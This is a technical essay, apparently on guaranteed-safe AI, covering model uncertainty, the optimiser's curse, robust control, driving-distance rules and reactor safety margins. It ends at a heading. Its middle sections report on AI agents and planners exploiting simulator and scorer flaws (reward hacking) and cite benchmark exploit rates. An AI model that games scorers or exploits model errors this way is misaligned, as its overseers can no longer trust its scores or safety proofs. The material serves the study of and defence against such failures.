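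By the rule of three, a company must drive about 300 million kilometres without an accident caused by an unknown scenario to be 95 per cent confident that such accidents happen less than once per 100 million kilometres. A hundred cars that each drive 1,000 kilometres a day would take more than eight years to cover that distance. If the company changes the software during that time, it also has to argue that the earlier kilometres still count.

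### A state in which anything may happen

Adding one extra state, "something else", is enough to keep any model sound. This state covers every situation the model can't describe, and anything may follow from it, including harm. The safety guarantee then depends on how easily the system can reach this state.

If the model puts no limit on the chance of entering the extra state "something else", the worst case is that the system enters it immediately, and the guarantee is vacuous. If the model limits the chance to ε at each step, the guarantee over n steps is the (1 − ε)ⁿ bound that Dalrymple and colleagues give for a model that may be wrong, so the extra state is another way to represent the same doubt.

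If the engineer treats the Good–Turing estimate of 0.0012 new hazards per hour as exact and counts each one as harm, the upper limit on the chance of harm is about 2.8 per cent for a day and 70 per cent for 1,000 hours. If the specification allows a 1 per cent chance of harm, the system may run for only about eight hours. This calculation assumes that new hazards appear at a steady rate, but a system that searches for unusual actions may raise that rate.

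The engineer can do much better by limiting the harm that unforeseen events can do. Suppose the tank heats a room through a sealed loop of pipes and nobody comes into contact with the water. A proof that the loop stays sealed then covers Legionella and every other contaminant that could harm people only by getting out, including those nobody has thought of. It doesn't cover an explosion, which could harm people by another route. The engineer also can't use this approach for the shower, because a shower is useful only if the water reaches people.

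## Optimisers that exploit errors in the model

A hazard rate measured over 10,000 hours of ordinary operation may not hold for a system that searches a world model for the best plan. The search may choose a plan outside ordinary operation, and it may choose that plan because the model overrates it. This is called model exploitation, and it can happen even when the model is unbiased and predicts almost every plan well.

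### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a factory has 1,000 possible schedules for a job, all of which would take 30 days. A simulator predicts the length of each schedule with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one day. The prediction for a schedule chosen in advance is right on average, but the shortest of the 1,000 predictions will be about 26.8 days, because the lowest of 1,000 such errors averages about 3.2 days below zero. A manager who trusts the simulator and picks the schedule with the shortest prediction will therefore expect the job to finish about 3.2 days earlier than it does.

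Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who always choose the option with the best estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A is overestimated by at least as much as B. The overestimate of B averages zero, because the estimates played no part in picking B. The overestimate of A therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if the estimates sometimes lead to the wrong choice.

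If the errors are normally distributed, the average disappointment grows slowly with the number of options. It is 0.56 standard deviations for two equally good options, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, it is still only about 6.4 for ten billion. The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in quality. If three options are one standard deviation apart, it averages 0.54, and the best option is chosen 73 per cent of the time. (The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.) Errors shared by all the options also do less damage. If the simulator is two days too optimistic about every schedule, the manager will be disappointed by two days but will still choose the right schedule.

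Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior. Suppose the true lengths of the 1,000 schedules vary around 30 days with a standard deviation of one day, and the simulator's errors have the same standard deviation. The shortest prediction will be about 25.4 days. Bayes' rule moves it halfway back to 30, to 27.7 days, which is correct on average. Ben-Haim questions where the manager would get the probabilities for this calculation. The correction also assumes normally distributed errors, and a world model's worst errors may be far from normal.

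### Rare, large errors

A model that gives the right score to all but one in a million actions will have about ten wrong scores among ten million actions. If each wrong score is equally likely to be far too high or far too low, the chance that at least one of the ten is far too high is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9 per cent. In that case, a planner that picks the highest-scoring of the ten million actions will choose one whose score is wrong.

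The danger depends on how much the planner searches. If it scores 1,000 random actions, it has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a wrong entry. If it scores a million, the chance is about 65 per cent. A tester who tries 100,000 random actions has only about a 10 per cent chance of finding one. The model's 99.9999 per cent accuracy is an average over all actions, so it doesn't apply to an action the planner chose for its high score. The per-step error bound for proofs fails in the same way if somebody estimates the chance of error from typical actions.

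### Agents that beat the simulator

Researchers who evolve designs inside simulators encountered this problem early. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, collects anecdotes about it. In one, a program was being evolved to brake landing aircraft gently. It applied a force so large that it overflowed the simulator's arithmetic, so the simulator recorded a force of zero and gave the program a perfect score.

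Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, found the same behaviour with a learned simulator. They trained a neural network to imitate a level of the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs for up to 2,100 time steps, then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. One version survived for an average of 2,086 steps there but 193 in the real game, where random play survives for 210. In early experiments, the agent learned to move in ways that stopped the imitation monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed.

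Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by making the imitation's predictions more random, so that a trick that worked once might not work again. At one level of noise, the agent survived for 918 steps in the imitation and 1,092 in the real game, well above the 750 needed to solve the task. With more noise, the real score fell to 753. Scores in the imitation fell steadily as the noise increased, so finding the best level required tests in the real game.

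Planners that use recent learned models have similar trouble. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested several publicly released models that predict compressed representations of future camera images. In one task, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. A standard planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 that the model rates best, samples new ones similar to those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. Plans taken after 11 rounds worked on 56 per cent of 148 problems. Plans taken after 30 rounds worked on only 39 per cent, although the model rated them better. After 60 rounds, the figure was 28 per cent.

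Tian and colleagues also measured how much of the difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans carried over to their true costs. The average fell from 85 per cent at round 10 to 44 per cent at round 20, so by then the planner was choosing mostly on the model's errors. They traced the errors to the training data, in which the recorded positions moved half as far as the images showed. The model had a normal validation loss, the usual measure of accuracy on data held back from training, but it underestimated how far an action moves the agent, and the planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. When they corrected the recorded positions and trained the model further, the success rate rose to 82 per cent.

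The problem isn't universal. In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier round had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 per cent. On the door task, an agent succeeded 88 per cent of the time when it stopped each search after 10 rounds and could plan again after a failed attempt. That result is reassuring for tasks where a failed attempt does no harm.

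### Scorers as models

A scorer, such as a set of automated tests for code, is a simplified model of what its designer wants. Goodhart's law, often cited here, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scorer.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real world. Any such case can be rewritten as reward hacking in the real world with a suitably faulty reward, but not all reward hacking can be rewritten as model exploitation. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable over large sets of policies, except in models that give all policies the same ranking as in the real world or score them all equally. Restricting the choice to a finite list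 of policies doesn't necessarily prevent exploitation.

This theorem counts every reversal, however small. A model that ranks a plan worth 9.99 above one worth 10 is exploitable by this definition, though the difference is too small to matter. The paper therefore also gives a looser definition that allows small reversals, and derives a planning horizon within which a model can't be exploited in that sense.

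Frontier AI models exploit faulty scorers at widely varying rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tested AI agents on tool-use tasks, found exploit rates ranging from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which was given further reinforcement learning to produce R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6 per cent. The difference between the two fits the idea that stronger optimisation for a score produces more exploitation, but it comes from only one pair of models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns against pooling rates from different tests or inferring a general trend from them.

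If a model exploits no flaws in one test, that is also only weak evidence that it won't exploit them in another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted flaws in 21 text-based games and found that a model's rate of exploitation in one setting didn't predict its rate in another.

Reward models, which are neural networks trained to rate answers, can also be fooled. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight of them on pairs consisting of a good answer and one designed to fool the model. On average, each model preferred the good answer in 67.5 to 84.1 per cent of pairs. But on one kind of attack, called hedge stripping, one model preferred the good answer only 21 per cent of the time. An AI system trained to score well with that model would be strongly rewarded for finding this weakness.

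### Penalties for doubtful predictions

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data without trying anything new. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, make the agent pessimistic wherever the data contain little information about what would happen.

MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step, in proportion to how wrong the model might be at that step. Suppose that for every state s and action a, the model's probability for any set of next states is within u(s, a) of the true probability. Let λ be the most that one wrong prediction can reduce the total reward. In a run of ten steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, λ is at most 10. The expected total reward in the model, minus λ times the expected total of u over a simulated run, is a lower bound on the real expected total reward.

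Suppose the model expects a reward of 9.5 from an unusual plan whose errors could add up to 0.5, and a reward of 7 from a familiar plan whose errors could add up to 0.02. After the penalties, the scores are 4.5 and 6.8, so the agent chooses the familiar plan and can count on an average of at least 6.8. In general, the chosen policy π̂ satisfies

J(π̂) ≥ max over π of [J(π) − 2λ ε(π)]

where J is the real expected reward and ε(π) is the expected total of u when π runs in the model. The agent does nearly as well as the best policy that stays where the model is accurate. The same reasoning limits harm. If the model gives the familiar plan a 0.1 per cent chance of an accident, the real chance is at most 2.1 per cent.

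MOReL divides combinations of state and action into known and unknown. In its model, trying an unknown combination sends the agent to a state where the run ends with a large penalty, much like the "something else" state that keeps any model sound. The amount of reward the method gives up depends on how likely a good policy is to enter the unknown region.

Both proofs need a true limit on the model's error, which nobody can usually compute for a neural network. In practice, both methods train several networks and estimate the error from their outputs. MOReL uses how much the networks disagree, but networks trained on the same data can agree on the same mistake. On the door task, Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement among five predictors. This raised success from 39 to 61 per cent, still well short of the corrected model's 82 per cent, presumably because all five had learned the same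 errors from the mislabelled positions.

### Limits on the search

Another remedy is to keep the planner close to behaviour that people already trust. Suppose a trusted method of choosing plans has a one-in-a-million chance of picking a badly mis-scored one. If the planner is constrained to be at most 1,000 times as likely as the trusted method to pick any given plan, its chance of picking a badly mis-scored plan is at most one in a thousand. This bound holds even if nobody knows which plans are mis-scored.

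One way to obey the limit is to choose at random from the top 0.1 per cent of plans, a design Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a "quantilizer". In the example with ten million actions, the top 0.1 per cent is 10,000 actions. Even if all ten wrong entries are among them, the chance of picking one is one in a thousand, whereas the full search picks one almost every time.

The limit prevents the planner from reliably choosing the best plan, or from doing anything that the trusted behaviour never does. It also has to apply to whole plans, because if it lets the planner double the probability of each action, a plan of ten actions can become 1,024 times as likely. The proof is also only as reliable as the estimate of one in a million, which has to come from a record of the trusted behaviour.

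Engineers can also restrict which actions are available. If a tank's timer has nine settings, they can test all nine, leaving no untested entries for a planner to find. Exhaustive testing stops working when actions combine, since ten choices in a row from nine settings make about 3.5 billion plans. Tian and colleagues tried limiting each action to the range in the training data. On the door task, success rose from 39 to 52 per cent. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, success fell slightly, from 64 to 61 per cent, and the planner still went on to lose 16 per cent of the problems it had solved. Almost every action was already within the normal range, and the planner was exploiting unusual combinations of them.

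Some remedies try to repair the model or catch its mistakes. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes running the planner, recording what really happens, and training the model further on those records. This corrects the errors the planner has found so far. Tian and colleagues use a small network to infer which actions would have produced the states the model predicts, and penalise plans whose actions don't match. This raised success on the door task to 76 per cent. Neither method gives a bound on the errors that remain.

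A verifier can also check each plan against a set of models and use the worst result, as with robust Markov decision processes. If one model in the set is right about the plan, the planner gains nothing from errors in the others. Suppose two models each mis-score one action in a million, independently. Across ten million actions, the chance that both models mis-score the same one is about one in 100,000. But if both models have the same errors because they were trained on the same data, the second adds no protection.

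### Can a planner exploit a sound model?

No planner can exploit a sound over-approximation, because such a model by definition never understates the chance of harm. If the verifier allows only actions whose chance of harm is at most 1 per cent in the model, the real chance for each action is also at most 1 per cent, regardless of how the planner chose it or how many others it considered.

This doesn't conflict with the theorem that imperfect models are exploitable, because that theorem concerns rankings. Suppose a model's upper limits for the tank's temperature are 47 °C with heater A and 46 °C with heater B, while the real maximums are 42.5 °C and 46 °C. The model ranks the heaters the wrong way round, so a planner looking for the cooler one will wrongly choose B. But both limits are correct, and the tank stays below 50 °C with either heater.

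An AI system searching for high-reward plans can exploit errors in the model. Suppose the system runs the tank, is rewarded for hot water, and may use any plan that the model proves will keep the water below 50 °C. The model includes heating of at most 3 °C a minute from the heater, but its author forgot that the circulation pump adds 0.5 °C a minute. Human operators rarely ran the pump while heating, so their records agree with the model almost perfectly. The AI system learns from the thermometer that the water gets hotter with the pump on, so it runs the pump every time. After nine minutes of heating from 20 °C, the model's upper bound is 47 °C, but the water can be at 51.5 °C.

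A model's record in ordinary use is therefore poor evidence that it is sound when an optimiser uses it. Testers need to search as hard as the optimiser will, for example by having a second program look for the sequence of switches that takes the real tank furthest above the model's limit. This is practical with a supervised tank but not with drug doses in patients.

A physical bound can sometimes replace the search. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, one fuse limits its electrical equipment to 23 kilowatts in total, and the timer cuts the whole supply after nine minutes. If everything starts at 20 °C, the energy supplied can't heat the water above about 49.7 °C, whichever devices the AI system switches on and in whatever order. The system could still exceed the temperature limit by bringing in heat some other way, such as through a hot tap, so the engineer also has to close off those routes.

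## Conservative models in control engineering, and what they cost

In robust control, engineers start with a simple model of a machine, set a limit on how far the real machine may differ from it, and prove that a controller works for every machine within that limit. The limit can cover errors they haven't identified, just as a fuse that limits a tank's total power also limits the heat from devices the model's author forgot. Robust control is probably the most developed way of proving things about systems that people know only roughly.

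### A loop with a delay

Suppose a motor turns a camera towards a target. A controller measures the angle x between them and turns the camera back at a speed of k times x. The number k is called the gain, and a larger gain gives a faster correction. If the controller reacts instantly, then

x′(t) = −k x(t),

and the angle shrinks exponentially. In this model every positive gain is stable, which means that errors die away.

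A real controller acts on a measurement that is slightly old. With a delay of d seconds, the equation becomes x′(t) = −k x(t − d). At the border between stable and unstable, the camera swings back and forth for ever without the swings growing or shrinking. If we put x = sin(ωt) into the equation, it holds when ω = k and ωd = π/2, so each correction arrives a quarter of a swing late. The loop is therefore stable only if

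kd < π/2.

With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the loop is stable only if the gain is below about 15.7 per second. At a gain of 20, the swings grow more than fivefold every second. *Control Theory Tutorial* plots the same kind of loop with a gain of 5, which stays stable until the delay reaches about 0.31 seconds.

Some machines also settle without any control. Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give an example of such a machine, which stays stable at any gain when there is no delay. Any delay, however short, limits the gain, and a one-second delay limits it to about 2.26.

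Engineers call anything that affects how a machine moves but is missing from the model "unmodelled dynamics". Examples include delays, bending parts and slow sensors. The model without delay is nearly perfect for slow movements, so an engineer who tested the camera only at low gains would have little reason to doubt the model.

### Limiting the error instead of describing it

The engineer could add the delay to the model, but there would always be something else to add. Robust control instead limits the total error, and does so separately for slow and fast movements. If we drive a linear machine with a sine wave, it responds with a sine wave of the same frequency but a different size and timing. According to LibreTexts' *Design for Robustness*, models of machines get worse as the frequency rises, because fast responses are hard to measure and hard even to produce in a repeatable way. The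 usual description is

P̃ = (1 + ΔW) P,

where P is the model's response at some frequency and P̃ is the real one. W is the weight, which the engineer chooses for each frequency, and Δ can be any stable response whose size never exceeds 1. Where W is 0.1, the real response may differ from the model's by up to 10 per cent.

A delay of 0.1 seconds causes an error of about 10 per cent at a frequency of 1 radian per second (roughly one cycle every six seconds) and about 96 per cent at 10 radians per second. At any frequency ω, the error never exceeds 0.1 × ω, so a weight of 0.1 × ω covers every delay up to 0.1 seconds. The same weight covers a motor that needs up to 0.1 seconds to respond, so the engineer doesn't have to know whether the real camera has a delay or a slow motor.

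The small-gain theorem, which George Zames published in the 1960s, then gives a test for stability. If a signal always comes back smaller after one trip around a loop of stable parts, it can't keep growing. For the uncertain machine, this means that the loop is stable if

W(ω) × |T(ω)| < 1 at every frequency ω.

Here T is the modeled response of the whole loop to a command at that frequency. For the camera, |T| is k/√(k² + ω²), so the product is always less than 0.1 × k, and every gain up to 10 passes the test.

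The true limit for a delay of 0.1 seconds is 15.7, so the engineer has given up about a third of the usable gain. Part of this loss comes from the straight-line weight, since a weight that matches the exact size of the delay's error raises the limit to about 14.8. The rest comes from the theorem, which uses the error's size but not its timing. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare explain that such methods treat every model in the set as a possible machine, so they are conservative to the extent that the set contains machines that couldn't exist.

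The notes also explain how to choose the weight. The engineer lists the possible machines, finds the largest difference from the basic model at each frequency, and picks a weight at least that large. In practice, this means measuring several copies of the machine, hot and cold, with light and heavy loads, and drawing a curve above the worst results. At high frequencies, where the measurements are unreliable, the engineer has to draw the curve by judgement. Once the weight is above 1, the real machine may respond in the opposite direction to the model. The test then requires the loop to respond weakly at those frequencies, so ignorance about the machine's fast behaviour limits how fast the controller can be.

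The proof is reliable only if the weight describes the model's error accurately. *Robustness and Performance Trade-offs in Control Design for Flexible Structures* (Balas and Doyle, 1994) showed that if the model and its error description don't fit the real structure, the controller may perform badly or be unstable when engineers install it. Tests with small sine waves can also miss what happens when a motor reaches its maximum speed.

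### Optimal controllers with no margin

Some optimal controllers tolerate modelling errors without being designed to. In the 1970s, theorists had a method for finding the controller that minimizes a combined penalty on errors and control effort, given a linear model. If this controller can measure the machine's full state, it stays stable even if the machine responds only half as strongly as the model predicts. Most controllers can't measure the full state, so designers added a Kalman filter, which makes the best possible estimate of the unmeasured part. They called the combination an LQG regulator.

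Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, examined whether this combination also has guaranteed margins, and his entire abstract is "There are none." His counterexample is a machine with two state variables and one sensor. Let m be the ratio of the machine's real response to its modelled response, so m = 1 means the model is right. The loop is unstable if

m > 1 + 1/(fg), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and g = 2 + √(4 + σ).

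The designer chooses q, the weight given to errors relative to effort, and σ is the strength of the random disturbances. If both are 1, a machine that responds 6 per cent more strongly than the model is unstable. If both are 1,000, the machine is unstable when it responds just 0.1 per cent more strongly.

The optimality proof is correct, so no controller has a lower average cost within the model. But the cost doesn't depend on what happens if the model is slightly wrong, so the method gives up margin whenever that lowers the cost. Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each design. He also suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the filter, which makes the filter suboptimal for the original model but may let the loop tolerate more model error.

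### Adaptive controllers that drifted

Adaptive controllers adjust their own gains while they run, but the proofs that they are stable still rely on knowledge of the machine. By 1980, theorists had proved that several kinds were stable. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) pointed out that all these proofs assume the designer knows the machine's relative degree, which is roughly the number of stages of lag between its input and its output. Every real machine has some unmodelled lag at high frequencies, so nobody knows this number.

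They simulated a machine that the designer believes has one stage of lag, with a time constant of one second. It also has two faster stages, which at low frequencies do little more than add a delay of about 0.13 seconds. The loop became unstable when the command included a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second, but a similar command at 8 radians per second caused no trouble. When they kept the command constant and added a disturbance at 8 radians per second to the measured output, the output seemed to settle, but one of the gains kept drifting until the loop became unstable.

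The gains drift because the controller changes each one at a rate proportional to the output error multiplied by a measured signal, and a disturbance in the output appears in both. The product of two sine waves with the same frequency usually has a nonzero average, so the gain keeps moving in one direction. A machine with only one stage of lag can tolerate a very large gain, but the additional lag makes large gains unstable, as the delay does for the camera. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. Halving the disturbance makes the system last four times as long, but any steady disturbance eventually causes failure.

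These were simulations, and Rohrs and colleagues chose some large signals so that the failures would happen within a reasonable time. In 1983 they concluded that the existing algorithms weren't serious practical alternatives to other methods. Their 1985 version was milder and allowed adaptive control where a backup controller or another "safety net" can guarantee stability. They also discussed adding varied, mostly slow test signals to the command, which can stop the drift, but warned that the system may still tolerate only an extremely small amount of modelling error.

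In a commentary printed with the 1985 version, Karl Johan Åström recommended checking whether the incoming signals are informative enough to learn from, and adding test signals or switching off adaptation if they aren't. He called this the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data". The later thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* reports that finding meaningful stability margins for adaptive controllers remained an open problem long after the early 1980s, and proposes a solution for linear machines whose whole state can be measured.

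### How far behind the next car?

The adaptive controllers failed because their proofs assumed too much, but assuming too little also has drawbacks, as the distance between two cars shows.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. All three worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driving systems. One of the rules sets the smallest safe gap between a car and the car in front of it. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car accelerates for as long as it takes to respond, and then brakes no harder than it is sure to manage. The gap has to be at least

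v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the most the rear car can accelerate while it responds, b is the braking that the rear car can guarantee, and B is the hardest braking of the front car.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the rear car may accelerate at 3 m/s² before it responds. The gap then depends strongly on the other three numbers.

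| Rear car's guaranteed braking (m/s²) | Response time (s) | Front car's hardest braking (m/s²) | Safe gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 111 |
| 6 | 1 | 8 | 66 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 8 | 42 |
| 6 | 1 | 10 | 77 |
| 6 | 1 | no limit | 122 |

If every car is 5 metres long, travels at 108 km/h and keeps a gap of 111 metres, a lane carries about 930 cars an hour. With gaps of 66 metres it carries about 1,520, and a busy motorway lane carries around 2,000. If the model sets no limit on how hard the front car can brake, the rear car has to treat any moving car ahead as if it could stop dead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that this assumption doesn't allow a normal flow of traffic. They also expect overly defensive driving to confuse human drivers, so too much caution can create risks.

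A less cautious assumption about braking allows a shorter gap but can be false. Suppose the rear car keeps a gap of 66 metres because it assumes that no car brakes harder than 8 m/s², and the front car brakes at 10 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car hits the front car at about 12 metres per second, or 42 kilometres an hour.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommend that regulators set these numbers, since the numbers determine what each driver may assume about the others. A regulation can settle who is to blame for an accident, but a car with good brakes can still brake harder than the regulation assumes. Settling blame fits the specification of RSS, which is that the car never causes an accident. They reject the stronger specification, that the car is never in an accident, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't prevent them from hitting it.

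The proof covers any length of time. Whenever the gap becomes too short, the rear car has to limit its acceleration during the response time and then brake at the guaranteed rate until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Since it always starts this response from a safe gap, it never hits the front car, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too short. With several cars nearby, the rear car calculates an acceleration limit for each and obeys the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* contains a machine-checked proof that the rule prevents collisions along a lane, and proves that the rule is optimal in that direction.

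### Robots that freeze in crowds

Worst-case assumptions can leave a machine with no permitted action. Suppose people stand 3 metres apart on a square grid, and each can walk at up to 1.5 metres per second in any direction. After about 1.4 seconds, every spot on the floor is one that somebody could have reached. A robot allowed to follow only paths that are certain to stay clear of everybody for two seconds won't find one, so it stops.

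Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this in 2010 as the "freezing robot problem". They argued that better predictions of where each person will go would not be enough to solve it in a dense crowd, because even exact predictions may leave no gap wide enough for the robot. People get through crowds because others make room for them, and a model that predicts each person separately leaves this out. Trautman and Krause proposed predicting the paths of the people and the robot together.

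Trautman and other colleagues later tested this idea in 488 runs among real people. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative planner. This is good evidence that the cooperative model is more useful and safer on average. But the model doesn't bound what people can do, since someone looking at a phone may not make room. Leaving people's behaviour unrestricted would avoid that mistake, but the robot would freeze again.

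Cautious models of biology can have a similar drawback. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a test that would reject a DNA sequence if any protein it codes for could help a virus enter a human cell. Ammann acknowledges that the test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

### Rules for cooling a reactor

US nuclear regulators have decades of experience moving from prescribing pessimistic assumptions to accepting realistic models with stated uncertainty. If a large pipe breaks in a reactor, the cooling water escapes, and emergency pumps have to replace it because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after the reactor shuts down. Rules from 1974 require the operator to show by calculation that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C).

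Appendix K to the rules prescribed pessimistic assumptions for the calculation. The operator had to assume that the reactor had been running at 102 per cent of its licensed power and that the decay heat was 20 per cent above the standard curve of the time. For some breaks, the operator also had to leave out the emergency water that arrived while the reactor was still emptying. In 1974 there were few large experiments to show how much of this caution was necessary.

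By 1988, researchers had done many more experiments, including deliberate losses of coolant in a small test reactor in Idaho. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded that the calculations prescribed in Appendix K were significantly more pessimistic than the new knowledge justified, and that they restricted some reactors unnecessarily and made electricity more expensive. It therefore allowed "best-estimate" models, which try to predict what would really happen, if the operator also calculates the uncertainty and shows a high probability of staying within the limits. In its guidance, the NRC accepts 95 per cent as high enough. Operators may still use Appendix K.

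Pessimistic assumptions reduce performance mainly because they add up. Suppose five independent, normally distributed uncertainties each have a 5 per cent chance of raising the peak temperature by more than 50 degrees. A reactor operator who assumes the bad value for all five adds 250 degrees. But the five together have only a 5 per cent chance of adding more than about 112 degrees, so the remaining 138 degrees are available for running the reactor at higher power. If the uncertainties have a common cause, some of that margin isn't available.

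How much margin an operator recovers depends on the reactor, but the gain from measuring power more accurately is easy to quantify. The extra 2 per cent of power in Appendix K allowed for errors in measuring the reactor's power, and in 2000 the NRC let operators with more accurate instruments assume a smaller error. Better flow meters have since allowed many reactors to raise their power by up to about 1.7 per cent, or 17 megawatts for a 1,000-megawatt plant. This is a good way to recover margin because it replaces a cautious assumption with a measurement.

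Removing the other margins is harder. When NRC staff considered relaxing the decay-heat rule in the early 2000s, they noted that the extra 20 per cent also compensated for effects that some approved models left out, such as water boiling in the passage leading down to the core. A model can be pessimistic overall even though parts of it are too optimistic, and correcting only the pessimistic parts can make it unsound. The 1988 approach also no longer gives a worst-case bound. It allows up to a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the limits if a pipe breaks, and that figure depends on the probabilities that analysts assign to each uncertainty. This is reasonable for reactors because large breaks are very rare.

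### Less caution without false assumptions

A proof that covers a shorter time has to allow for less movement. In the crowd, each person can move only 0.75 metres in half a second. If people are half a metre wide, that leaves a gap of one metre between neighbours, which a narrow robot can use if it can stop within half a second. The robot then repeats the check with new measurements. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes methods of this kind, including RSS, as guaranteeing that a car won't cause a collision in the next one or two seconds.

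A two-second check isn't enough by itself for a car on a motorway. In the worst case above, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about six and a half seconds to stop, so each check must also confirm that the car can still stop safely, as in the black-box simplex design. The RSS gap ensures this by including the full braking distance. Similarly, the half-second check works for the robot only if standing still counts as safe, even when someone walks into it.

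Engineers can also check a condition during operation and choose the assumption that fits. If a car can brake at 6 m/s² on dry roads but only at 4 on wet ones, it can keep a distance of 66 metres in dry weather and 111 metres in rain, instead of always keeping 111. The camera's controller can record the age of each measurement and reduce the gain from 10 to 2 whenever the delay exceeds 0.1 seconds. At a gain of 2, the loop stays stable with delays of up to about 0.78 seconds. The engineer then has to prove that the switching is safe, because repeatedly switching between two stable controllers can cause instability.

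Such a check can come too late, as with the monitor on the leaking tank. The rear car can't observe how hard the front car can brake until the front car brakes that hard. In the simulations by Rohrs and colleagues, a monitor on the output alone would have detected little wrong for a long time, but a monitor on the gains could have detected the drift early.

Narrowing a system's task rules out more of the worst cases. A delivery robot that stays in a fenced lane doesn't need a model of crowds, and a car that drives only in dry weather doesn't need the longer wet-road gap. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that many narrow applications can together cover a wide range of uses, because people can reuse the process for building them. Each application still needs its own evidence, and something has to keep the system within its limits. If rain starts while the car is on the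 motorway, it needs a way to increase its gap to 111 metres before it has to brake hard. A specification that depends on many people's free choices, such as avoiding a financial crisis, may have no narrow version worth proving.

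## Verification and validation of engineering simulations

Engineers who simulate bridges, engines and spacecraft have a routine for gathering evidence about a model. They check the program, estimate its numerical error, work out the effect of uncertain inputs and compare the results with experiments. Somebody then judges whether the simulation is good enough for a particular decision. A simulation may be good at predicting how far a beam bends and poor at predicting when it breaks. The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) therefore recommends deciding early which quantities matter and how accurately the simulation must predict them.

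### Checking the program and the time steps

Suppose a program simulates the heated tank and includes the heat it loses to a room at 20 °C. The heater alone would warm the water by 3 degrees a minute, and the water loses 0.05 degrees a minute for every degree by which it is warmer than the room:

T′(t) = 3 − 0.05 (T(t) − 20).

To check the program, the engineer needs a problem with a known answer. One way to create such a problem is to choose the answer first, which engineers call a manufactured solution. For the temperature to follow 20 + 0.2t², the heater would have to supply 0.4t + 0.01t² degrees a minute. The engineer runs the program with this heater input and checks that the temperature after nine minutes approaches 36.2 °C as the time steps get shorter. If the programmer forgot the heat loss, it will approach 38.6 °C instead. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) also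 requires engineers to consider changes to the compiler and the computer, which can alter the results of a previously correct program.

A correct program still has numerical error. With one-minute steps, the program calculates the warming rate at the start of each minute and uses it for the whole minute. The true rate falls as the water warms, so the result is too high. For the real heater, the program gives 42.185 °C after nine minutes with one-minute steps, 41.961 °C with half-minute steps and 41.851 °C with quarter-minute steps. The first halving lowers the result by about 0.22 degrees and the second by about 0.11. If each further halving lowers it by half as much as the one before, the remaining changes add up to another 0.11 degrees, and the result settles at 41.74 °C. This equation is simple enough to solve exactly, and the exact answer is also 41.74 °C.

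Most real problems have no exact solution, so engineers rely on this kind of estimate. They use it for time steps and for the mesh, the grid of small cells into which a program divides an object. A common rule, Patrick Roache's grid convergence index, increases the estimate by 25% as a safety margin when there are three levels of refinement. For the tank, that gives about 0.14 degrees.

The estimate is meaningful only if the results converge as the mesh gets finer. In the standard equations for elastic metal, the stress at a perfectly sharp inside corner is infinite, so the computed stress there keeps rising with each refinement. The computed bending of the part still converges, so an engineer who checked only the bending would not learn that the stress figure is meaningless.

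### Comparing the result with a measurement

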